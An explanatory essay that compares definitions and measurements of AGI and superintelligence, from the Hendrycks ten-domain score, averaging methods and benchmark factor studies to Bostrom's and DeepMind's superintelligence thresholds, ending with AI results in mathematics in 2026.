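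Differences in g leave about half the variation in people's test scores unexplained. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme organises mental abilities into three levels, with g at the top, about 16 broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and comprehension-knowledge (what someone has learned from their culture). Psychologists worked out the groups by searching a century of test results for tests that correlate with each other more strongly than g alone would explain. Most major IQ tests now follow the scheme.

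### A score for AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the scheme into ten domains worth ten points each. The examples below are typical of the tasks.

| Domain | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
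| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has rotated | 0 | 4 |
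| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can write new questions if a company has trained its model on the old ones. It leaves out physical skills. It also leaves out economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. It correctly gives a pocket calculator a low score, at most three points for arithmetic and quick sums. However, a score of 100 per cent requires mastery of every domain, which is more than a college degree implies.

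A year after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the definition's scores still listed only the same two models. Other indices show progress since GPT-5 but measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group, rates GPT-5 at 150 on its capability index and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at about 162. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 57 in October. Its index averages tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, so the match with GPT-5's AGI score is a coincidence.

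Newer models would very probably score above 57 on the ten domains. For example, GPT-5 earned nothing for working out unstated rules from feedback, and Astra has to do something very similar in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Improvement in memory storage is less certain because, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, what Astra learns during a run is lost when the run ends. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect mostly ordinary research and engineering to close the remaining gaps. Khoja, who worked on the definition, gives a 50 per cent chance that some system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030.

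### Turning ten scores into one

GPT-5's total of 57 per cent is the arithmetic mean of its scores in ten domains, so a point in any domain is worth the same and full marks in mathematics can make up for having no lasting memory. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so high scores can't make up for a zero. GPT-5 scores 0 for memory storage, which makes its geometric mean 0. If that score rose to 1 out of 10, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 58 per cent and the geometric mean from 0 to 49 per cent.

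Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on a family of averages:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean. Negative values of p penalise low scores more. Fourati calculates the average for every p from −1 to 1, replacing zero scores with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works, and averages the results. GPT-5 scores 24 per cent and GPT-4 scores 7 per cent.

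This measure is extremely sensitive to the weakest domain. One extra point for memory storage would roughly double GPT-5's score, to about 48 per cent. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero would get just under 40 per cent, whereas the arithmetic mean would give it 90 per cent.

The case of Henry Molaison suggests that neither extreme is right. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. He needed care for the rest of his life, but he could hold a conversation and his IQ stayed above average. An arithmetic mean would lower his score by at most ten points, which seems too few for such a severe disability. A geometric mean could lower it to nearly zero, although he still had much of what people ordinarily call intelligence. A strict average like the geometric mean is better for judging whether a system could work for months without supervision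 than for judging how intelligent it is.

Fourati argues that 24 per cent is realistic because it is close to the 18 per cent that GPT-5 Pro scored on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because percentages on different tests have no common scale. The best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 has since reached 91 per cent, but that score does not measure memory or hearing.

A strict average also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the abilities. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning combines full marks for deduction with zero for adaptation. Fourati shows that a weighted geometric mean of the parts would lower the reasoning score to 1.9. Dividing abilities further tends to produce more zeros, for people as well as machines. A tone-deaf adult might get zero for musical judgment, and an unweighted geometric mean would then reduce their whole auditory score to zero.

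Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total score can mislead. For example, a system that scored 90 per cent overall but had no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

### Intelligence as a cluster

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that general intelligence is a set of abilities together with the mechanisms that keep them working together, rather than a list. Philosophers of science call this a homeostatic property cluster, and their standard example is a biological species. Tigers resemble one another because they interbreed and share ancestors, and a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. In people, one ability can compensate for another. For example, someone too tired to keep a long sum in their head can use a rule they learned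 at school.

Reynolds would therefore give more weight to abilities that correlate strongly with g in people or that support many others. A provisional set of weights gives reasoning 14 per cent, memory storage 7 and speed 6. These weights would raise GPT-5's score from 57 per cent to about 64. This result is awkward for Reynolds, who objected that equal weights give too high a score to a system that can't retain anything.

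The more useful part of the proposal tests whether abilities last. An evaluator teaches a model some new facts and procedures, checks that it has learned them, and tests it again after one, three and seven days in fresh sessions with no notes or tools. The score is the average share the model retains. Two further scores measure whether the model's profile keeps its shape under changed conditions and whether repeated attempts reduce its errors. Reynolds combines the three with a geometric mean, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a combined score of 0.54.

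The same approach could help evaluators decide how much credit a model deserves for what its harness does. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds such as feeding a model very long inputs because it has no lasting memory. Reynolds suggests weakening such a support and then removing it. In an invented example, one system's score for retrieving facts falls from 80 to 65 per cent without its search tool, while another's falls from 80 to 20 per cent without the long input in which it kept the facts. The search tool extended an ability the first system already had, whereas the long input largely substituted for an ability the second system lacked.

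Reynolds also makes predictions that could prove the account wrong. One is that after a three-day delay, models that retain little of what they are taught will lose more of their skill at new reasoning problems than models that retain a lot. This seems unlikely for a language model whose network is frozen, because a fresh session on Thursday starts in the same state as one on Monday. The model should reason equally well in both, however little it remembers. By Reynolds's own criterion, that result would count against the claim that robust reasoning depends on lasting memory. Engineers can preserve a model's abilities by keeping a copy of the network, even if human abilities need one another to survive.

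### Human tests on machines

A test that is valid for people may measure something else in a machine. For example, a person who hears a few nonsense words and has to put them in alphabetical order must hold them in memory. A language model can refer back to the words at every step because they stay in its input. Both may get the right answer, but only the person's success is evidence of the kind of working memory psychologists meant to measure.

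*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) takes the extreme position that any general factor in language models comes from their architecture, correlations in their training data, their sensitivity to prompts and how they split up text, and therefore has nothing in common with human g. The paper calls this a theorem, but it is a claim about causes and needs evidence.

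Factor studies have found that models' scores on different tests correlate even more strongly than people's. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 language models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73, with a general factor that accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90 per cent among 19 models on five benchmarks. But the number of factors varies with the models and tests. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors, for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning, and a lower average correlation of 0.56.

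A strong general factor could arise without a general ability if developers improve everything at once, as phone manufacturers do with cameras, chips and screens. Krakauer tested this by subtracting the trend over time from each benchmark, and the first factor still explained 77 per cent of the variation. But factors other than release date could also raise all the scores together. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models had higher general scores (r = 0.54), and companies also differ in how much they spend on training and data.

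Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as companies have begun to specialise. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024. The later group contained only four models, so the drop is suggestive at most. Krakauer also reports that after removing the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between five benchmarks were negative, averaging −0.24, and takes this as a sign of specialisation. The average is not evidence of specialisation, because when five tests contribute about equally to a factor, the scores left after removing it must sum to roughly zero for each model, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The few pairs that stayed positive, such as advanced mathematics and graduate-level science, are better evidence of distinct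 abilities.

The studies give less support to the levels of the human scheme below g. Ilić and Gignac expected their 12 tests to form four of its broad abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. That model did not produce a sensible solution. A model with a general factor and one combined factor for reading and knowledge fitted better. How they classified the tests may partly explain this. They classified a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a story as fluid reasoning, but it correlated at 0.95 with a reading test. They also left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the language models had learned in training.

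These results make it reasonable to rank language models by an average score, but they don't show that a model with a high average has a broad range of abilities. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary and can't correlate with anything, so factor analysis can't detect an ability that all the models lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. A doctor can usually assume that a patient who can explain a difficult word can also remember tomorrow's appointment, but the same assumption about GPT-5 would have been wrong.

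Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this mistake by testing each ability directly instead of inferring it from the others. Their score is therefore easier to defend as a record of the tasks a model can do than as a measure of the mental abilities those tasks reveal in people.

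## What "general" and "human-level" leave unspecified

Hendrycks and colleagues could put a number on GPT-5 because they had first decided which abilities to test, how much each was worth and which people to compare it with. Most claims that a system has human-level general intelligence leave some of this open. Such a claim is incomplete until it fixes six things:

- the set of tasks
- the weight each task has in the result
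- the reference class, meaning the people the system has to match
- the threshold, meaning how well it must do and on how many tasks
- the resources and tools it may use
- the reliability required, meaning how often it may fail at a task it can do

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which grade performance (how well a system does a task) separately from generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). The performance levels are Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), Competent (at least the median skilled adult), Expert (the 90th percentile), Exceptional (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). Morris and colleagues classify AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins,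 as a narrow Superhuman system and the ChatGPT of 2023 as a general Emerging one.

DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which proposed comparing systems with people on ten mental faculties, such as perception, memory and social cognition. One profile it describes is a system that beats the median person on all ten.

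| | OpenAI's charter | Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Burnell and colleagues, median profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Economically valuable work | A wide range of non-physical tasks, with no list | Tests of ten faculties, many still to be built |
| Weights | Not stated | Not stated | Every faculty must pass; weights within each are open |
| Reference class | "Humans" | Adults who have the skill in question | Representative adults who finished secondary school |
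| Threshold | Better than humans at most of the work | 50th percentile on most tasks | Above the median on every faculty |
| Resources and tools | Little human direction; cost not stated | Open, and may vary by task | The same tools for people and machines |
| Reliability | Not stated | Not stated | Repeated runs measure uncertainty; no minimum |

### Tasks and weights

Morris and colleagues object that the charter's tasks may leave out part of intelligence, since artistic creativity and emotional skill don't always have a clear economic value. It is also unclear whether the charter covers physical work, though they take OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that it does not. The set of tasks may also change as machines improve, because work that a machine does almost for free can lose much of its market value.

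The word "most" is ambiguous unless a definition says how to weight different kinds of work. In a hypothetical economy, 60 carers earn $20,000 each, 30 clerks earn $40,000 and 10 surgeons earn $200,000. A system that outperforms the clerks and surgeons, but not the carers, covers two of the three occupations. Those two account for 73 per cent of all wages but only 40 per cent of workers. The system is therefore AGI if "most" refers to occupations or wages, but not if it refers to workers.

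OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which specifies none of the six. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's newer principles focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

An evaluator can avoid choosing weights by counting only the worst result. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups sets of tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and a system's score for each family is its lowest score on any set in that family. High scores on other sets can't offset a low one, but one badly designed set can determine the family's score.

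### Reference class and threshold

Levels of AGI compares a system with a different group of people for each task. For English writing, the group is only adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes sense for each task separately, but it sets a very high standard overall. An average accountant is Competent at accountancy, but to be Competent at translation and at reading X-rays, she would have to match the median translator and the median radiologist. If the list contains many specialised tasks, no human reaches the level called Competent AGI. That level might be a good description of a machine that could replace specialists in most fields, but as a definition of human-level general intelligence it would exclude ordinary healthy adults.

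Burnell and colleagues avoid this by using the same group of people for every task. Even so, a system that beats the median on all ten faculties does better than the median person. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If the scores followed bell curves and each pair correlated at 0.5, which is about the usual figure for mental tests, one person in eleven would be.

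Anyone setting a threshold must also decide how many tasks a system may fail. Morris and colleagues decline to give a percentage. They expect it to be very high but below 100, because individual people also perform unevenly across tasks and still count as generally intelligent. A system that reaches the required level on 85 out of 100 tasks passes if the rule is "most" but fails if the rule is 90 per cent.

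### Resources and tools

Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They acknowledge that this awkwardly makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the web. At a minimum, they require that people get the same tools as the machine. Morris and colleagues would base the comparison on actual practice, so a self-driving car would be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids.

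Cost can be part of the definition too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a survey in which AI experts forecast when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that drafts contracts better than any lawyer but costs ten times as much wouldn't meet this definition. It could meet it a year later if electricity became cheaper, even if its abilities hadn't improved. The experts' median forecast was 2047 for this milestone and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both forecasts predate much of the recent progress, but the 69-year gap between two similar-sounding milestones shows how much the wording can matter.

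### Reliability

A system that can do a task may still fail at it some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of one original and three close variants, and every model answered each question six times. The paper used these answers to calculate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times.

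The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 86 per cent of families. Small differences between models on a single try became large when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on complete families.

The distribution of errors matters as well as their number, because predictable failures are easier to work around than random ones. Astra answered 97.8 per cent of single questions correctly. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have completed about 70 per cent of question families. It completed 92.4 per cent, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong almost every time.

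None of this shows that the models are less reliable than people. Four people tried each original question once, without tools, and got 90.8 per cent right, which is lower than the single-try score of any of the top five models. Nobody asked them to answer 16 times, but if they had and their errors were random, they would have completed about 21 per cent of families. The true figure would probably be higher because some questions are easier than others.

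Kelly and colleagues used only questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong, so the models would probably do better on everyday questions. They also kept a family of questions only if at least three of the four people had solved its original question, which raised the human score. That score was 80.3 per cent before this step and a later quality check.

The comparison here also depends on how the types of question are weighted. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematics and procedures, while the models did the reverse. An evaluator could therefore make people look better by adding more questions about pictures.

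### No free lunch

It might seem that an evaluator could avoid choosing tasks by including every possible one. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, shows why this doesn't work. It concerns methods that search for good solutions by trying one possibility after another without repeating any. For any two such methods, a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(y | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(y | f, m, a₂)

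The sum covers every possible problem f, and y is the list of results a method finds in its first m tries. If all problems count equally, every method, including trying possibilities at random, does equally well on average. A related theorem establishes the same result for learning methods and their errors on cases they haven't seen.

Suppose three boxes each contain a red or a blue ball, so there are eight possible arrangements. A player opens the first two boxes and guesses the colour in the third. Whatever the player sees in the first two, the third is red in one arrangement and blue in another, so every rule for guessing is right in exactly four of the eight. But if a factory always fills all three boxes with the same colour, only two arrangements can occur. Guessing the colour already seen is then always right, and guessing the other colour is always wrong.

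So no system can do better than the others on average when all possible tasks are weighted equally. A system can still do better over a very large set of tasks that share some structure, as real-world tasks do. Failing to do better on the remaining tasks matters little. Almost all long sequences are patternless, so an equal average over all of them mostly measures performance on noise, and nobody considers a person less intelligent for being unable to predict coin tosses.

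### Is generality relative?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a system can be AGI only relative to a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing, memory, data, time and tools. Given these, the system must meet nine conditions, such as breadth, robustness and the ability to transfer what it has learned. Majumdar concludes that an unqualified claim that a system is AGI is undefined rather than false, and dismisses "human-level" as a "sociological comparison".

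The first theorem states that the same system can be AGI relative to one distribution of tasks and not another. The proof uses two distributions, one containing only a task the system does well and the other only a task it does badly. This is a weak argument against generality, because a distribution with one task has no breadth. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator would be general relative to long division. The proof also doesn't establish all nine conditions. Two of them require that earlier experience and access to tools improve performance, and a high score doesn't show that either one does.

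A second theorem is meant to show that generality is fragile. Suppose the definition lets a system fail on 5 per cent of tasks. If the system fails any task, someone can add more of that task to the distribution until the failures exceed 5 per cent. Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes are enough, but the theorem covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate. A smaller change would work only if the system was already failing on some tasks. Morris and colleagues also have a practical answer to such cases, which is that if a system keeps passing new tasks that testers add, its remaining failures eventually become too unusual to matter.

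Majumdar's own mathematics suggests another reply: a system that reaches the threshold on every task in a finite list reaches it however the tasks are weighted, because the lowest average any weighting can produce is the system's score on its worst task. The claim still depends on the list, and Majumdar points out that adding one hostile task could overturn it. But the list can be very broad. Genewein and colleagues measure progress over all computable tasks "or another very broad set", and a system that did well on nearly everything in such a set would be general in a useful sense.

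Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is AGI, and that a system can't certify itself as AGI. The same kind of limit applies to much simpler questions, such as whether a program will ever print a particular word. Engineers still test individual programs and sometimes prove things about them.

### Are people general?

A different objection is that people make a poor standard because they aren't general either. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that evolution specialised people in what they needed to survive, and that people think they are general because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is bad compared with an ordinary modern chess program and seems good only because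 other people are worse.

Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

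That answer undermines the claim about unlimited resources, but it doesn't show that people are narrow, because most of the possible problems it counts are the patternless ones that make the no-free-lunch theorem true. The chess example concerns performance, which "Levels of AGI" separates from breadth. Chess programs play much better than Carlsen, but he can also cook, hold a conversation and learn a new card game.

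Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy can't be good at infinitely many tasks, because the energy available for each would approach zero. This assumes that each task needs its own share, but someone who learns to read can use that skill for recipes, contracts and novels. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but warn that the tasks can also interfere with one another.

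Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast a system learns. But they say that they have not defined "utility", so it remains unclear which tasks outside the human range count. Like AGI, the new term also needs a reference class of humans and a threshold for exceeding them.

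Their claim about specialisation doesn't depend on either name. They predict that a system built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry won't match a specialist at either task unless it contains specialised parts. Researchers could test this without deciding whether human intelligence is general.

### One claim under several definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026, shows how much a verdict can depend on these choices. It introduces DAF-AGI, a procedure for comparing definitions when a public matter, such as a regulation or a contract, depends on the answer. The paper applies it to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. That claim is a composite of arguments common between 2023 and 2025, not a quotation from a particular person.

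| Kind of definition | What it counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if people accept the tasks as broad enough |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Levels of AGI | Performance and breadth | No, only Emerging |
| Psychometric | A full profile of human abilities | No, because of gaps such as lasting memory |
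| Skill acquisition | Efficient learning of new tasks | No, because of low scores on new puzzles |
| Deflationary | Nothing, since it rejects a single threshold | Declines to answer yes or no |

The performance and psychometric definitions can use the same reference class, the well-educated adult, and still classify the same system differently. The performance definition lets the person making the claim choose tasks on which the system outperforms the adult. The psychometric definition requires the system to match the adult across all ten abilities, so a severe weakness in one counts against it.

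The claim was certified only under the performance definition, which is unsurprising because it was a claim about outperforming people on tasks. One author also wrote the claim, chose the definitions and did all the scoring. The paper acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other evaluators would reach the same verdicts.

The evidence came from sources published in 2024 and 2025, but the "Emerging" verdict rests on Morris and colleagues' September 2023 assessment of models. The skill-acquisition verdict relied on the best ARC-AGI-2 competition score of 2025, which competitors far surpassed in 2026. An evaluator who repeated the exercise with Astra would need new evidence for both verdicts. The claim could still meet the performance definition as easily as before, because whoever made it could still choose the tasks.

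## Superintelligence: better than whom, at what, and by how much

Anyone who calls a system superintelligent has to say which tasks and which people they have in mind, just as they would for AGI, and how much better than those people the system is. Most definitions describe the margin only with a word such as "far" or "greatly". Under Genewein and colleagues' more specific definition, a superintelligent system would beat tens of thousands of experts who had worked together on a single problem for ten years.

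### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that, because designing machines is one of these activities, there would be an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines.

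Good's definition leaves open whether a machine that equalled the best specialist in every field would be ultraintelligent. Such a machine would far surpass any single person overall, but it would not surpass the best chemist at chemistry. Good also mentioned an estimate that one whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and wondered whether some whales were ultraintelligent. His definition excludes them because it depends on achievements, and whales don't surpass people at intellectual tasks such as algebra.

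In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* narrowed the required breadth to "many very general cognitive domains" and specified that the comparison is with the best current minds. Wilks (2019), in *Danger Ahead With AI*, notes that Bostrom concedes the definition is vague. Wilks adds that it has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones such as arithmetic and chess.

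Bostrom then distinguished three forms of superintelligence:

- Speed. The system can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude.
- Collective. The system consists of many smaller minds, and together they vastly outperform every existing system across many very general domains.
- Quality. The system can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, though it need not be faster than they are.

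### Is a fast human-level mind superintelligent?

A mind that ran 10,000 times as fast as a person's could do five years of work on a PhD thesis in less than five hours. But if a proof depends on an idea that a particular person would never have, a faster copy of that person wouldn't find the proof either. A fast human-level mind is therefore superintelligent if the task has a time limit, but may not be otherwise.

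Wilks objects that speed can't be sufficient for superintelligence, since nobody thinks of fast calculators as superintelligent. This is true of speed alone, but Bostrom also requires the system to do everything a human mind can do, which a calculator can't.

Speed and the number of minds are partly interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to this part of Bostrom's book, suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, because it can take on each member's job in turn. But a group can't always match a fast mind. Someone who thought and worked ten times as fast could find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. Groups also lose time communicating. Their main advantage is that members know different things and try different approaches, although a single fast system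 could vary its approach too.

Quality is more clearly a separate property. Bostrom explains it by comparing people with other animals. A chimpanzee given a thousand years would presumably still not learn calculus. But quality isn't completely distinct from speed. With unlimited time and paper, a person could carry out every step of any computer program by hand, so "can't do in practice" partly means "can't do in the time available". Quality is also the hardest of the three to measure. It's obvious what doubling a mind's speed or a group's size means, but as the reading guide points out, it isn't clear what it would mean to multiply quality.

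### Is a large company superintelligent?

A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, which no individual could do. But *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second per move. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* similarly argues that companies are superhuman at work that divides well among many people, and human-level or worse at other work.

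In 1998, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence, arguing that they are not intellects and do worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, he said, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The second reason is weak because a company can appoint a spokesperson, and a group that can always hand a task to its best member need never do worse than that member. The better reason for excluding companies is that on many tasks they do no better than one talented employee.

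The 2014 definition also excludes existing companies, because it requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform every current system, companies included. Oddly, a single AI that could do everything a large research company does would count as superintelligent, because it would greatly outperform the best human minds, but ten thousand AI agents with the same output would not, because they would only equal an existing collective.

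### DeepMind's threshold

Genewein and colleagues set one high bar for individuals and collectives alike, partly to avoid having to tell them apart. In their usage, a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. The definition has four parts:

- Tasks. The system is superhuman at virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human interest and activity.
- Comparison group. Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. They may come from anywhere in the world, and the group gets credit for the best result that any of its members or teams could achieve.
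- Reliability. The system consistently does better than such groups.
- Speed. It also takes less time, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work, which is roughly the effort of an entire specialised research field or a very large company.

The speed condition is hard to combine with "virtually all tasks". To find out whether a drug prevents dementia, researchers may have to follow patients for ten years. A faster mind could shorten the planning and analysis but not the wait, unless it could simulate the patients accurately enough. The condition makes more sense if it applies only to the thinking a task requires.

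### Why the date is fixed

People become more capable as their tools and education improve, so the bar for superintelligence would rise every year if the comparison group could use the latest technology. At the extreme, people could equal any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. The same problem arises for Bostrom, who argued that his three forms of superintelligence are equivalent in their "indirect reach" because each could eventually build the others. By that standard, people are already superintelligent if they can build a superintelligence.

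The definition fixes the date at 2010 to rule out experts building a superintelligence and using it to solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues say that experts with 2010 technology could not do this within ten years. That is a plausible historical claim, but the definition doesn't guarantee it, since 200,000 years of coordinated work on AI might have produced a lot of progress.

A fixed date also makes the definition less useful for some purposes. A system could meet it in 2036 and still lose to people using 2036 tools, including AI. Anyone who wants to know whether people could compete with the system or control it needs to compare it with those people. The fixed date also makes it too easy for a system to beat people at recent tasks. Experts limited to 2010 technology would struggle to repair software written in a language that appeared in 2015, however clever they were.

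Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative "human obsolescence" definition that does not require a date. It counts a system as superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. This could be much harder to meet, because people working with an AI may keep improving its results long after it has surpassed them. The test would have to let people overrule the system, because otherwise a system that ignored all advice would pass automatically.

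They rejected this definition mainly because it invites the misunderstanding that people would be obsolete. Even if people could no longer improve a system's work, they would still have to direct it towards results they found useful and worthwhile. This is a good argument against the name, but a weaker one against the test, which measures only whether people improve the system's performance.

### One system, two names

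An AI that matched the top experts in every field would be superintelligent by many people's standards, but Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* calls it "full" AGI, while acknowledging that no human has this kind of intelligence. The text reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform collective human expertise. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They place a system with expert-level ability across fields between AGI and superintelligence, though they accept that it is arguably a form of superintelligence.

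Two forecasters could therefore expect such a system at the same time but call it different things, one AGI and the other superintelligence. The US government uses the term more loosely than any of these, and now applies "Super Intelligence" to all AI.

| Definition | Better than whom | At what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" |
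| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much" |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | The best current human minds | Many very general domains | "Greatly" |
| Keep the Future Human | Collective human expertise | All domains | "Far", in breadth, quality, speed or other respects |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years with 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Reliably better, and perhaps ten times faster |

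AlphaFold is an easy case. Every definition in the table excludes it, because predicting the shapes of proteins is all it can do.

### A million copies of an expert

A million copies of an expert-level model are a harder case. Working at human speed, they would do 200,000 years of work in about ten weeks, but they could finish the experts' project in that time only if they could divide it perfectly among themselves.

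Suppose that two of the project's ten years are spent on a chain of steps that each need the result of the one before, and that the rest of the work divides perfectly. The million copies outnumber the 20,000 experts by fifty to one, so they finish the divisible part in about two months. They still need two years for the chain, so overall they are less than five times as fast as the experts. Adding more copies would not shorten the chain, but speeding them up would. If each copy also thinks ten times as fast as a person, the whole project takes less than three months.

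Working faster may not be enough to produce better work. A million copies with the same blind spot will all miss the same idea. A commenter on the reading guide doubted that numbers help much even among people. He argued that there are perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers today as in the eighteenth century, but not a thousand Mozarts. He also estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He blamed the way science is organised, since researchers can read only so many papers. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, which would also explain the decline. If they are right, extra researchers are still useful, but each new discovery takes more of them.

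AI copies could avoid some of the organisational problems because they can share what they learn much faster than people can. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. They also say that nobody yet knows which kinds of problem such groups could solve. The million copies would therefore meet DeepMind's definition only if working in groups helped with virtually all tasks, not just those that divide easily.

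### The mathematics of October 2026

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark built on their definition would be completely impractical. It would need a control group of 20,000 experts working for ten years, which nobody is likely to hire. They also acknowledge that people given a superintelligence might not recognise it, especially if they used it only for mundane tasks. Famous unsolved problems are a rough substitute for the control group, because a research field has already tried to solve them.

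AI settled two such problems in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture from around 2000 that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

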